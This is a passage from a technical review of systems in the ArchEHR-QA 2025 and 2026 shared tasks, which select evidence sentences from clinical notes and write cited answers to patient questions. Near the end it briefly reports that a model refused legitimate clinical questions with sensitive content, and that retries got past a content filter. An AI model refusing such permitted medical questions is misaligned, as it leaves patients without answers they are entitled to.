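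Yurt and colleagues (team sebis) compared the two methods on a notebook computer with 48 GB of memory, because privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sending records to a cloud service. They used the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B without further training and fine-tuned two encoders, the general-purpose DeBERTa and the clinical Bio_ClinicalBERT. The 20 development cases contain only 121 essential sentences, so the team had Llama 3.1 70B write ten new cases modelled on each original, which added 1,818 labelled sentences.

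On the development cases, the embeddings had a strict F1 of 51.7 and the best encoder, Bio_ClinicalBERT with synthetic data, had 50.6. One version of DeBERTa labelled every sentence relevant. On the test, the embeddings had 51.6 and Bio_ClinicalBERT had 44.4, a score no better than returning every sentence would get.

This is good evidence that 20 cases are too few to train a classifier, but weaker evidence about embeddings and cross-encoders in general, because the embedding model has 8 billion parameters and Bio_ClinicalBERT has 108 million. Yurt and colleagues also tried MedCPT, an off-the-shelf cross-encoder about the same size as Bio_ClinicalBERT. It scored 47.6 on the development cases, below the fine-tuned Bio_ClinicalBERT. Model size may therefore matter more here than architecture.

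The embedding method had nearly the same F1 on the development and test cases, but precision fell from 48.6 to 37.9 and recall rose from 55.4 to 80.7. The same cutoff passed 32% of the sentences in the development cases and 61% in the test cases. Similarity scores have no fixed meaning from one set of notes to the next, and it was partly luck that the changes in precision and recall offset each other. A hospital that tuned such a cutoff on a few dozen notes would have to keep checking it.

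Kadusabe, Kaushik and Lawless (2025) combined the two methods in *DKITNLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*. They retrieved sentences with embeddings from BioBERT, a biomedical encoder, and reranked them with a fine-tuned cross-encoder before a language model wrote the answer. Their citations had a strict F1 of 35.5, compared with about 40 for citing every sentence in that year's test. Retrieval may not be the only cause of the low score, because in 2025 the organisers scored only the sentences that the final answer cited.

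### Labelling with a large language model

The leading teams used a large language model to label sentences, either one at a time or with the whole excerpt in view. In *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) tried ten prompts on a range of models. When a model labelled each sentence separately, its labels were inconsistent from one sentence to the next. Showing the whole excerpt and asking for a "minimal and sufficient" set often lowered recall, because models dropped sentences that held part of the evidence. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models return output that the software couldn't read. For most of the proprietary models, the best prompt was a simple one that favoured recall by asking for every sentence that could help answer the question.

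Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) show in *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* what goes wrong when a model is given one sentence at a time. They used Llama 3.1 8B with 30 labelled example sentences in the prompt, and the model mostly matched words, as a similarity score does. For a question about a patient's oxygen flow, it labelled a sentence mentioning hypoxia and respiratory failure as not relevant. For a question about why doctors had chosen a procedure over medication, it labelled two sentences essential because they contained the procedure's acronym, although neither gave a reason for the choice.

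Majeedi and colleagues won Subtask 2 by having GPT-4.1 label all the sentences together. Their system, Neural1.5, first had the model explain why labelled sentences from the development cases were or weren't essential, and used these explanations as examples in the main prompt. The model then read the whole excerpt, gave each sentence a relevance score from 0 to 10 with a reason, and marked it essential or not. The same optimiser tuned this prompt and their question-rewriting prompt, but it had a much better target here because it directly maximised F1 on the development cases.

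Hosen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each sentence from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a direct answer, a confirmed diagnosis or the outcome of a drug, and a 4 meant something that qualifies such a finding, such as the context of a test result. Background scored a 3, and normal findings and headers scored lower. The system kept sentences that scored 4 or 5, or those that scored 3 if there were none. The team describes this as favouring recall, but its recall of 62.1 was lower than that of all six teams ranked above it. If the model's reply failed or was unreadable, the software selected the first three sentences of the note. This fallback is harmless in a competition, but in a clinic it would produce normal-looking citations unrelated to the question.

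Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with learning to rank, an older technique in which a trained model ranks sentences by relevance. They based their method on language models, using a few worked examples and having the model review its choices.

### Voting over several runs

A language model that samples its output can give different labels each time it reads the same note. Self-consistency voting makes use of this by running the model $R$ times and counting. Let $y_i^{(r)}$ be 1 if run $r$ labels sentence $i$ essential and 0 otherwise. Neural1.5 keeps the sentence if

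$$v_i = \sum_{r=1}^{R} y_i^{(r)} \;\ge\; \left\lceil \frac{R}{2} \right\rceil$$

With five runs, a sentence needs three votes. The table shows five invented runs on the eight sentences of the bile-duct case.

| Sentence | Label | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | essential | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| 2 | supplementary | | | yes | | | 1 |
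| 3 | not relevant | | yes | | | | 1 |
| 4 | not relevant | | | | | | 0 |
| 5 | essential | yes | yes | yes | | yes | 4 |
| 6 | essential | | | | yes | yes | 2 |
| 7 | essential | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| 8 | supplementary | | | | yes | yes | 2 |

The majority vote keeps sentences 1, 5 and 7, for a strict F1 of 0.86, while the five separate runs average 0.80. It removes sentences 2 and 3, which were each chosen once by accident. It also removes sentence 6, the blocked stent, which is essential but which the model usually missed. Taking the union keeps all seven sentences that any run chose and scores 0.73. A threshold of two votes does best here, at 0.89.

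Majority voting across runs reinforces whatever the model tends to do. If runs are independent and each has a 70% chance of choosing a given sentence, a majority of five will choose it 84% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will choose it only 32% of the time. Voting therefore improves selection when the model is usually right and its errors are random, but worsens it where the model tends to make the same mistake.

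Shields-Menard and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which missed many relevant sentences because it labelled most sentences not relevant. They ran it 20 times per sentence and called a sentence essential if at least two runs did. A sentence with a 15% chance of being picked in each run has an 82% chance of meeting that threshold. Their best configuration also cited sentences labelled only supplementary, and its strict F1 on the development cases was 52.7. F1 fell to 34.1 without the low threshold and to 30.3 without repeated runs as well, so most of the gain came from the threshold. On the test, against the final labels, the system had a recall of 76.7 but a precision of only 30.4. Its F1 of 43.6 was barely above the score for citing every sentence.

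Two of the 2026 teams submitted both a single system and a vote, which gives a rough idea of how much voting adds. Arvan and colleagues scored 59.7 with their best single run and 62.9 with a vote of seven runs. Jonker and colleagues scored 56.0 with a version of Grok and 58.8 with a vote of three models. They considered the difference minimal and not worth running several models for. That may be right for a clinic, but in the competition 2.8 points separated first place from sixth.

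### Majority vote or union

The table lists 2026 test results for the systems discussed here, with the score for citing every sentence worked out from the sentence counts.

| Team | Rank | Models | How the system chose | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural1.5 | 1 | GPT-4.1 | at least 3 of 5 runs | 60.2 | 67.6 | 63.7 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 3 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | answer first, at least 4 of 7 runs | 59.3 | 67.0 | 62.9 |
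| Yale-DM-Lab | 4 | o3, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | union of three models | 52.3 | 75.7 | 61.9 |
| HealthNLP_Retrievers | 7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | score of 4 or 5 out of 5 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 60.2 |
| BIT.UA-AAUBS | 11 | Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 2 of 3 models | – | – | 58.8 |
| sebis | – | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | similarity cutoff | 37.9 | 80.7 | 51.6 |
| sebis | – | Bio_ClinicalBERT | fine-tuned classifier | 32.4 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
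| (every sentence) | – | – | – | 28.6 | 100 | 44.5 |

The oldest OpenAI model in the table came first, so the choice of model evidently wasn't decisive. Half a point separated Neural1.5 from OptiMed in second place. Replacing two or three wrong sentences with essential ones is enough to gain half a point on this test.

Neural1.5 and Yale-DM-Lab made opposite choices about how many votes to require. Converted into sentences, Neural1.5 returned 513, of which 309 were essential, and Yale-DM-Lab returned 661, of which 346 were essential. The union therefore found 37 more essential sentences at the price of 111 more wrong ones. (The teams also used different models and prompts, so not all of this is due to the voting rule.)

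Whether that is a good trade under F1 follows from a short calculation. With $T$ correct sentences among $C$ returned, and $E$ essential sentences in total, F1 equals $2T/(C+E)$. Adding one more sentence that has a probability $p$ of being essential raises the expected score only if

$$p > \frac{T}{C+E} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

For a system with an F1 near 64, an extra sentence is worth returning if it has at least a 32% chance of being essential. Only 25% of Yale-DM-Lab's extra sentences were essential, so its F1 is lower.

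On the development cases, however, Irankhah and Fodeh found that the union scored far higher than majority voting, 64.2 against 53.4. Majority voting had a precision of 72.9 and a recall of 42.2, while the union had 64.7 and 63.6. They concluded that missing relevant evidence appears more harmful than including extra sentences. But their formula for a majority, $\lceil n/2 \rceil + 1$ votes, gives three when $n$ is three, so if each model ran once, all three had to agree on a sentence. The experiment would then show that unanimity is too strict, and an ordinary vote of two out of three could have beaten both.

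The same team reached 65.3 on the development cases after a post-processing step that they describe as conservative filtering. Recall rose from 63.6 to 81.0 in that step. Removing sentences cannot raise recall, so the step must also have added some.

Whether it is worse to miss a relevant sentence or include an irrelevant one depends on how the selected sentences are used, which F1 doesn't measure. Missing a sentence does more harm when the answer-writing step receives only the selected sentences, because that step can ignore an irrelevant sentence but can't recover a missing one. Neural1.5 works this way, so if it misses the second ERCP in the bile-duct case, the answer can't mention it. Hosen and colleagues, and Irankhah and Fodeh, make a missed sentence much less serious by also giving the answer-writing step the full excerpt.

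Citing too much is a bigger problem when a clinician has to check the result. Yale-DM-Lab returned about 14 sentences per case, from excerpts that averaged 34 sentences. A clinician who has to read 14 sentences to verify a 75-word answer might as well read the whole excerpt. A system could sensibly use a low threshold for the sentences the writer sees and a higher one for the sentences the reader has to check.

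Simply giving recall more weight would not work well on this benchmark. Under F2, a variant of F1 that treats recall as twice as important as precision, Yale-DM-Lab would lead Neural1.5 by 69.5 to 66.0. But returning every sentence would also beat Neural1.5, with a score of 66.7.

To estimate how much sentence selection limits the final answer, Shields-Menard and colleagues gave their writing step the correct labels. The "Relevance" score was 49.2 with only the essential sentences, 39.4 with the supplementary ones added, and 32.1 with the system's own selection. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of perfect selection, because the reference text in that phase of the competition consisted largely of the essential sentences, and the system copied its selected sentences unchanged whenever they fitted into 75 words.

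### Selecting first or answering first

All the methods so far choose evidence before writing an answer. Soni and Demner-Fushman tested whether that is the right order, using three open models on 100 test cases. In the first arm, the model wrote the answer and its citations together. In the second, it wrote the answer first and added citations in a separate step. In the third, it received only sentences that had passed a filter and wrote a cited answer from those. The table gives strict micro F1.

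| Model | Together | Answer first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 40.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 42.4 | 47.7 | 42.2 |

All three models did best when they answered first and worst when they selected evidence first. Soni and Demner-Fushman conclude that constraining the evidence creates a bottleneck.

The result is real, but the filter explains more of it than the order does. The filter ranked sentences by cosine similarity to the questions, using embeddings from MiniLM, a small general-purpose model. Even the far larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B had a strict F1 of only 51.6 in the 2026 test, about ten points below the best language models. Llama 4's recall fell from 41.8 when it wrote and cited together to 32.8 when it worked from filtered sentences, and its precision fell slightly too. The filter made almost no difference for Mixtral.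 A simple program that copied the top-ranked sentences until it reached the word limit scored 46.2, more than any of the models that worked from filtered sentences. The filter had already removed some evidence, and the models evidently left out more.

Answering first helps because a model with a separate citation step cites more sentences. With this step, Llama 4's recall rose from 41.8 to 47.6 and its precision fell from 62.4 to 56.9. Additional citations raise F1 when the share that are essential is greater than half the current F1, and across the three models that share was high enough, at roughly 35% to 42%. Models that wrote and cited together were citing too little, and telling them to cite more might have worked equally well.

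Soni and colleagues count 20 of the 24 described systems in the 2025 competition as selecting evidence before answering, including the winner, LAMAR. That team had one language model write synthetic examples and a second one use them to pick out the relevant sentences. Its strict F1 was 58.8, seven points above the best answer-first result in the dataset paper. But selecting first was so common that it will appear at the bottom of the ranking as well as the top, and the FK team, which seems to have had no separate selection step, scored 57.3. Selecting first is clearly workable when a good language model does the selecting, but these results don't show that it is better.

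### The answer-first pipeline

Arvan and colleagues built the most developed version of the opposite order for their 2026 entry, UIC-AIHealth4All. The pipeline has three stages:

1. The model reads the questions and the full excerpt and writes several candidate answers of 70 to 75 words, each citing note sentences.
2. The model receives the candidates together with the excerpt and labels every sentence. A sentence is essential only if removing it would leave the candidate answers unsupported.
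3. The model writes the final answer from the essential sentences, and optionally the supplementary ones.

They argue that it is easier to judge whether a particular statement still has support once a sentence is removed than whether that sentence is relevant to a question. Support is much more definite than relevance, since almost anything about a patient's liver is relevant to a question about her liver. They also argue that the smallest sufficient set of evidence depends on what the answer will say, so no one can determine it before the answer is written.

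This is a good argument, and it matches the benchmark's definition of an essential sentence as one the answer must cite. But a mistaken candidate answer can make the wrong sentences look essential. Writing several candidates reduces this risk, unless they all make the same mistake.

The scores provide little support for drafting an answer before selecting sentences. The three-point gain that Arvan and colleagues cite as support came from voting across seven runs instead of using their best single run, and they call the diversity of the runs its primary driver. The best single run scored 59.7, almost exactly the median of all entries, which Jonker and colleagues give as 59.8. Neural1.5, which labelled sentences without first writing an answer, finished 0.8 points ahead with an older model. Arvan and colleagues also varied the number of candidate answers and the amount of reasoning between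 runs, so they couldn't isolate the effect of any one choice. A proper test would keep the model, the prompt and the number of votes fixed and change only whether the model sees candidate answers.

### From development cases to the test

Teams had 20 labelled cases for drawing examples, tuning prompts and choosing thresholds. Most systems with published scores on both these cases and the test set did worse on the test set.

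| System | Development precision | Development recall | Development F1 | Test precision | Test recall | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 55.6 | 81.8 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 67.0 | 62.9 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 54.8 | 81.0 | 65.3 | 52.3 | 75.7 | 61.9 |
| sebis, embeddings | 48.6 | 55.4 | 51.7 | 37.9 | 80.7 | 51.6 |
| sebis, Bio_ClinicalBERT | 36.0 | 85.1 | 50.6 | 32.4 | 70.7 | 44.4 |

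UIC-AIHealth4All had the largest fall in recall, from 81.8 on the development set to 67.0 on the test set. Arvan and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two sets of cases. Part of the fall comes from how they made the comparison. The development score comes from the best single run in about 35 experiments, and a score chosen this way on only 20 cases is usually partly luck. One essential sentence is worth 0.8 points of recall on so small a set. The test score comes from the seven-run vote, a different and stricter system.

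However, the cases did differ in a way that would lower recall. Development cases have about 6 essential sentences on average, and 2026 test cases have 9.7, about 60% more. The number of sentences that UIC-AIHealth4All labelled essential rose only from 8.9 to 11 per case. Its pipeline may partly explain this, because it ties the evidence to candidate answers of fixed length, and a 75-word answer can draw on only a limited number of sentences, however long the note is. Yale-DM-Lab's union had no such limit. If its test run included the post-processing step, as seems likely from the scores, its output grew from about 9 to 14 sentences per case, and it lost only five points of recall.

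Leaving cases out during tuning doesn't solve this problem. Yurt and colleagues used cross-validation, scoring each development case with a classifier trained on the others, and Bio_ClinicalBERT still lost six points on the test. Cross-validation guards against memorising individual cases, but it doesn't account for the next set of notes being longer and containing more evidence.

### Comparing 2025 with 2026

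The best strict F1 rose from 58.8 in 2025 to 63.7 in 2026, but the 2026 test used different cases, with a higher share of essential sentences. Citing every sentence would have scored about 40.4 in 2025 and 44.5 in 2026, so this baseline rose by 4.1 points while the top score rose by 4.9. The best system covered 31% of the distance from the baseline to 100 in 2025 and 35% in 2026.

The task also changed in a way that makes high recall easier. In 2025, a system got credit only for sentences it could cite within its 75-word answer, whereas in 2026 it returned a list of sentence numbers.

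The relabelling during the 2025 competition adds to the uncertainty. It lowered team ArgHiTZ's strict F1 from 60.5, the highest under the preliminary labels, to 50.1. This drop is more than twice the apparent gain between the two years.

Some of the gain probably reflects better methods. The Neural team's score rose from 56.0 to 63.7 and the UIC team's from 51.6 to 62.9, both more than the baseline rose. But UIC's recall in 2025 was only 48.2, and some of its later gain must come from no longer having to fit every citation into a short answer. Running the 2026 systems on the 100 test cases from 2025, with the same labels and form of output for both years' systems, would separate the improvement in methods from the change in the test.

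## Writing the answer from the chosen evidence

Once a system has chosen its evidence, it has to turn a few sentences from the note into an answer. Copying them is safest, but letting a language model write freely, with the note in its prompt, usually gives a more readable answer. Most systems use an approach between these two. Moving further from copying lets a system fit the answer to the question better, but also gives it more chances to add something the note doesn't support.

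### Copying sentences into a template

Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, built a system close to pure copying. It has four steps:

1. An extractor labels each note sentence relevant or not. In the submitted version this was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.
2. The same model drafts a template for the particular question, a short frame with slots for evidence.
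3. Software fills the slots with the extracted sentences, word for word, and adds their numbers.
4. If the result is longer than 75 words, the model shortens it and keeps the citations.

After step 3, every content sentence in the answer is also in the note, so the slots can't contain an invented drug or an altered dose, whatever the model does. This is a stronger guarantee than any prompt instruction can give.

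The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of sentences. On the development cases, the extractor's precision was 56% and its recall was 73%, so it copied sentences it should have left out and missed others it needed. The guarantee also doesn't cover the frame, which the model writes. In the team's example, the question is about an emergency operation on a patient's aorta. The frame opens with "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences from the note. The first gives the reason, a ruptured aneurysm. The second describes the operation, and the third reports that the wound is healing well. All three are copied faithfully, but the frame presents the healing wound as a reason for surgery.

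Step 4 ends the guarantee altogether because the model may reword anything. In the example, the model replaced the wound sentence with "See also" and a sentence number, leaving a citation with no statement attached. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit often forced this step. Sentences in ArchEHR-QA excerpts average about 15 words, and a case averages 6.6 essential sentences, so copying all the essential ones would take roughly 100 words. A clinic without a word limit could stop after step 3.

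The copying system scored 42.0 overall in the 2025 competition. Yoadsanit, Lekuthai and colleagues (2025), in *LAMAR at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, scored 49.1 under the same preliminary labels. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write freely, with model-written answers as examples. The copying system was 4.8 points behind on citations and, by subtraction, about 9.4 behind on similarity to the reference text. Some of that gap must come from the models, because the copying system used Gemma 3 27B, which is much weaker than the other two. Extraction didn't need a model as large as Gemma, since a small clinical classifier trained on 58,000 synthetic sentences achieved an overall score of 41.9.

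### Rewriting from the cited sentences

Constrained rewriting lets the model use its own words but limits the material it can draw on. Irankhah and Fodeh do this in two stages. The model first drafts an answer of 70 to 75 words that stays close to the note's wording and cites each sentence it uses. It then rewrites the draft using only the cited sentences, keeping the medical terms and values and removing the citation markers.

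Here the limit is only an instruction, and a model can break it even when it uses only the cited sentences. In the bile-duct case, one sentence in the notes records that doctors left the stones in place because the patient's blood clotted too slowly. Another records that her liver tests kept rising. A rewrite could join them as "her liver tests rose because the stones were still there". Neither sentence gives that cause, though it is plausible and each half of the claim has a source. Irankhah and Fodeh report this kind of error, where a model combines several pieces of evidence into a paraphrase that they only loosely support.

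Their published development scores are hard to compare because some average more measures than others. All the averages include ROUGE, BERTScore, BLEU and SARI. BLEU counts short word sequences shared with the reference answer, and SARI rewards keeping, adding and dropping the same words as the reference does. On the average of these four, GPT-5.2 with the two stages scores 33.6, and OpenAI's o3 with a single prompt scores 27.4. A combination of three models scores 33.5, so the extra models seem to have added nothing.

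About two thirds of the gain over o3 comes from BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words. A prompt that tells the model to stay close to the note would be expected to raise these scores, since clinicians reuse the note's wording too. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the answers became more faithful, and the comparison changes the model as well as the prompt.

### Merging several candidate answers

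Majeedi and colleagues have GPT-4.1 write five candidate answers from the selected sentences, with a sampling setting that makes the candidates differ. Another prompt merges them and keeps only the claims that the candidates consistently support.

This applies voting to statements, so it has voting's strengths and weaknesses. An invented detail that appears in only one candidate will probably disappear, but so will a true detail that most candidates leave out.

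Candidate answers can agree on a claim that the note doesn't support. All five answers to the bile-duct question might mention that medicine can sometimes dissolve sludge, because the model learned this in training, and merging would then keep the claim. The merging prompt forbids outside knowledge, but the published template apparently includes only the question and the candidates, so the model would have no note to check them against. Majeedi and colleagues don't report a score without merging.

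Jonker and colleagues selected one candidate answer instead of merging several. GPT-4.1 acted as the judge, choosing among answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, first for faithfulness and then for completeness. The chosen answers scored 35.6, while Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 35.5. The researchers concluded that the gain didn't justify using a judge.

### Fine-tuning a small model

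A prompt describes the style of answer a developer wants, while fine-tuning changes the model so that it writes that way by default. AL-Smadi (2026), in *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using a method that needs only one consumer graphics card. The method, QLoRA, compresses the model's original weights to 4 bits each and leaves them fixed. Training adjusts only a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

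$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. AL-Smadi set $r$ to 32. For a 2,500 by 2,500 matrix, that means training 160,000 numbers instead of 6.25 million.

AL-Smadi first trained the model on 30,000 question-answer pairs from emrQA to teach it the language of clinical notes. The second stage was 20 passes over the 20 development cases, to teach it how the benchmark's clinicians write. The model was bound to overfit with so few cases, and AL-Smadi accepted that it would overfit to the clinicians' style, but did not want it to overfit to the facts of the cases.

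The system scored 32.87, just below the median of 32.9 that Jonker and colleagues report. It was within a point of the winner on BLEU and ROUGE but more than six points behind on AlignScore and MEDCON. The model seems to have learned the clinicians' phrasing better than their choice of facts and terms, which is plausible with 20 examples. AL-Smadi doesn't report what each stage contributed, and the emrQA stage may have helped little, since that dataset trains models to extract passages rather than compose a paragraph. Still, a model that a hospital could run on its own hardware scored higher than two systems built on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

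### The 2026 answer-generation results

The table gives results for nine teams on the 47 test cases, together with their ranks at selecting evidence.

| Team | Rank, answers | Rank, selection | Overall | MEDCON | AlignScore | BERTScore | SARI | ROUGE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WisPerMed | 1 | 12 | 36.3 | 43.1 | 31.7 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 27.8 | 9.9 |
| TAMU-NLP-Lab | 2 | 6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 34.5 | 46.2 | 59.6 | 27.4 | 9.7 |
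| BIT.UA-AAUBS | 3 | 11 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 30.2 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 26.4 | 8.6 |
| Neural1.5 | 4 | 1 | 35.2 | 40.9 | 34.3 | 43.5 | 57.7 | 25.6 | 9.4 |
| HealthNLP_Retrievers | 5 | 7 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 43.8 | 59.2 | 25.4 | 7.0 |
| OptiMed | 6 | 2 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 37.4 | 43.1 | 56.5 | 25.2 | 5.7 |
| QU-NLP | – | – | 32.9 | 37.0 | 25.3 | 43.0 | 55.4 | 27.0 | 9.4 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 9 | 3 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 24.5 | 41.8 | 57.2 | 24.2 | 6.1 |
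| Yale-DM-Lab | 13 | 4 | 31.0 | – | 22.1 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 23.1 | 9.1 |

The top six teams are within two points of each other, and first and second differ by only 0.1. The order depends on the measure. OptiMed, for example, has the lowest BLEU in the table but the highest AlignScore.

The two sets of ranks hardly match. WisPerMed ranked twelfth at selection but wrote the highest-scoring answers, while Yale-DM-Lab ranked fourth at selection and thirteenth at answers. Among the eight teams in the table with both ranks, the rank correlation is −0.57. Eight teams is a small sample, and most of them are in the table because they did well at one subtask or the other. Choosing teams this way tends to produce a negative correlation by itself, so the result doesn't mean that good selection makes answers worse. But if good answers depended heavily on good selection, some positive relationship should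 still be visible.

One likely reason is that several systems didn't depend on their own sentence selection. BIT.UA-AAUBS wrote its answers from the whole excerpt, so its eleventh place in selection couldn't hurt the answers. HealthNLP_Retrievers and Yale-DM-Lab supplied the full excerpt alongside their selected sentences.

Writing the answer also requires choosing among the selected sentences. Yale-DM-Lab selected about 14 sentences per case, far more than fit into 75 words, so the writing model had to pick out the most important ones. F1 doesn't measure the quality of that choice because it counts all essential sentences equally.

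Answers also score higher when they are written like those of the benchmark's clinicians, whatever evidence they use. WisPerMed may have been good at this. Its paper is listed in the CL4Health programme as "Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Grounded EHR Question Answering", and this kind of prompting often means finding solved cases similar to the new one and using them as examples. If WisPerMed did so, its model would have seen the most relevant examples of the clinicians' style. The choice of model probably matters too. Jonker and colleagues found that scores varied little between the eleven prompts they tried and more between models. The two lowest-ranked systems in the table both used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

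Yale-DM-Lab's software cuts off every answer at 75 words, which may also have lowered its score. Arvan and colleagues asked the same two models for answers of the same length, 70 to 75 words, and 36% of the outputs on test cases broke a rule at the first attempt, almost always the word count. If Yale-DM-Lab's drafts ran over as often, many of its answers lost their endings.

A cleaner test would give one writing model the sentences that different teams selected and compare the answers. Shields-Menard and colleagues' test with correct labels was close to this, but their system mostly copied the sentences it was given, so selection affected its answers more than it would affect those of a system that rewrites.

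### Directness and length

Rules that keep an answer faithful can also keep it from answering the question. In one development case that AL-Smadi reprints, a patient with migraine asks where her dizziness comes from, because she has never heard of a migraine that makes the head spin. The note covers her scans, her new medication and advice about caffeine, but doesn't explain the dizziness. The clinician explained it anyway, in a sentence that begins "Based on clinical knowledge" and has no citation. Most of the systems' prompts forbid outside knowledge, so a model that followed them strictly would have to leave out the one thing she asked about. The clinician's label is a reasonable compromise, since it tells the reader which part of the answer the note can't confirm. (The next sentence, that migraine with aura can also cause dizziness, has neither a label nor a citation.)

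Another patient asks whether a cardiac catheterisation, an "invasive, risky procedure", was necessary. The clinician answers that the patient had worsening heart failure and that the procedure showed a need for milrinone, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. The clinician never says that the procedure was necessary, and uses terms such as "congestive hepatopathy". The discharge instructions in the same note are plainer: "You had a cardiac catheterization that showed you would benefit from milrinone." Sentences copied from notes are often hard for patients to read because clinicians write notes for each other. Hospitals write discharge instructions for patients, so a system could make its answers plain and faithful by preferring sentences from those instructions where they exist.

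Majeedi and colleagues require the last sentence of the answer to address the patient's question directly. This ensures a direct reply, but a worried reader would probably prefer it first, and the end is most likely to be lost if software cuts the text.

Hosen and colleagues enforce the word limit by cutting the answer at 75 words and then going back to the last full stop, if that keeps at least 60% of the allowed length. Otherwise they add a full stop to the broken sentence, which could change its meaning. For example, "She needs no further surgery unless the fever returns" could become "She needs no further surgery." Arvan and colleagues instead return a faulty answer to the model with a description of the error and ask for a correction. All their outputs eventually complied. This takes extra model calls, but the model can select what to drop, and the reader gets complete sentences.

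### Plain language

Arvan and colleagues also compared their system's answers with the clinicians' on 45 features of language, using the 20 development cases. One of them was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of US schooling a text requires:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The clinicians' answers averaged a reading grade of 10.7 and the model's 13.9, a gap of 3.2 grades, although the two sets had almost the same number of words and sentences. The model's sentences were about two words longer, which accounts for roughly 0.7 of a grade. The rest must come from longer words, at about one extra syllable in every five words. The model also used fewer function words such as "the" and "of" (34% of its words, against 41% for the clinicians), which suggests that it used more nouns and adjectives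 in the same amount of text.

The formula measures word and sentence length, not whether a patient understands the text. A patient who has had an ERCP may know the word, however many syllables it has. Still, the model's answers also scored as harder to read on two other readability measures, and the differences were large for such a small sample. The clinicians' answers aren't easy to read either, because the benchmark requires a professional register.

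To narrow the gap, Arvan and colleagues split the writing into three calls. The model first writes an answer with no limits, then rewrites it in the clinicians' register, and finally shortens it to 75 words. The team had been requesting accuracy, style and brevity in a single prompt, and reasoned that these goals compete. With three calls, the grade fell to 12.5, which closes a little over 40% of the gap, and the overall score on the development cases rose from 32.2 to 34.1. The three-call version took 9.5 times as long, and the team built it after the deadline, so it has no test score. No clinician or patient compared the two versions. Each rewrite could also change a fact, so a system that works this way should check the final text rather than the first draft.

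Hosen and colleagues suggest that plain wording lowered their score, because simpler words overlap less with a technical reference answer. This can happen, but they offer little evidence that it affected their system. Their prompt asked for precise medical terminology, and they didn't measure readability. They rely on their high SARI score, but Arvan and colleagues' much denser answers scored only two points lower.

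### When the record has no answer

Sometimes the record doesn't contain the answer, and the right response is to say so, which is called abstention. In the bile-duct case, the patient asks about Udiliv, which the excerpt doesn't mention. A good reply would be something like "The discharge summary does not mention Udiliv. It describes two procedures to clear the duct." The reply could then suggest asking the doctor about the medicine.

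The reply should name the text the system searched, because one excerpt can't show that the whole record doesn't mention a drug, let alone that the patient never took it. Wrongly saying that something is absent could mislead the patient as badly as an invented fact. The reply should also answer any parts of the question that the note supports, since many questions have several parts and the record may answer only some.

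Whether to answer at all depends on how likely the answer is to have support and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the record supports the answer, $w$ the cost of giving an unsupported answer, and $a$ the cost of withholding a supported one. Answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$ and abstaining has an expected cost of $pa$, so the system should answer only if

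$$p > \frac{w}{w+a}$$

If an unsupported answer is nine times as bad as a needless abstention, the system should be at least 90% sure that its answer is supported before giving it. Estimating this probability, $p$, is the hard part. An empty set of selected sentences is a strong sign that the evidence is missing, and wide disagreement between candidate answers is a weaker one. A template system should clearly abstain when it has nothing to put in its slots.

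Current pipelines tend to suppress these signals. When Hosen and colleagues' system finds no strong evidence, it accepts weaker evidence so that the writing step always has some to use. Irankhah and Fodeh allow their selection model to return an empty list, but they left cases without evidence out of the examples, so none shows an empty list as the correct answer. Competition scoring gives teams little reason to change this, because every case has a clinician's answer as its reference, and a short statement that the note doesn't answer the question would usually share few words with it.

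A system also has to distinguish missing evidence from a technical failure or a refusal. In Arvan and colleagues' experiments, a content filter silently blocked the response in 11 cases, and the model itself declined to answer in eight cases with sensitive clinical content, some of which may be among the 11. Seven of those eight were among the 20 development cases. Retrying usually got past the filter but not the model's refusals. A patient who receives "no answer found" after such a failure could wrongly conclude that the record doesn't contain the answer, so the message should say that the system failed to produce one.

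None of these teams reports a test of abstention, though ArchEHR-QA's labels would make one fairly easy to build. Researchers could delete the essential and supplementary sentences from some excerpts, leave other excerpts intact, and count how often a system abstains in each group. Both counts are necessary because a system that always abstained would score perfectly on the altered excerpts but answer no questions from the intact ones.

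## Attaching and formatting citations

A finished answer needs citations that software can process and a reader can follow. The form of a citation determines how much text the reader must search to find the evidence, and which errors software can catch before the reader checks it.

### Four forms of the same citation

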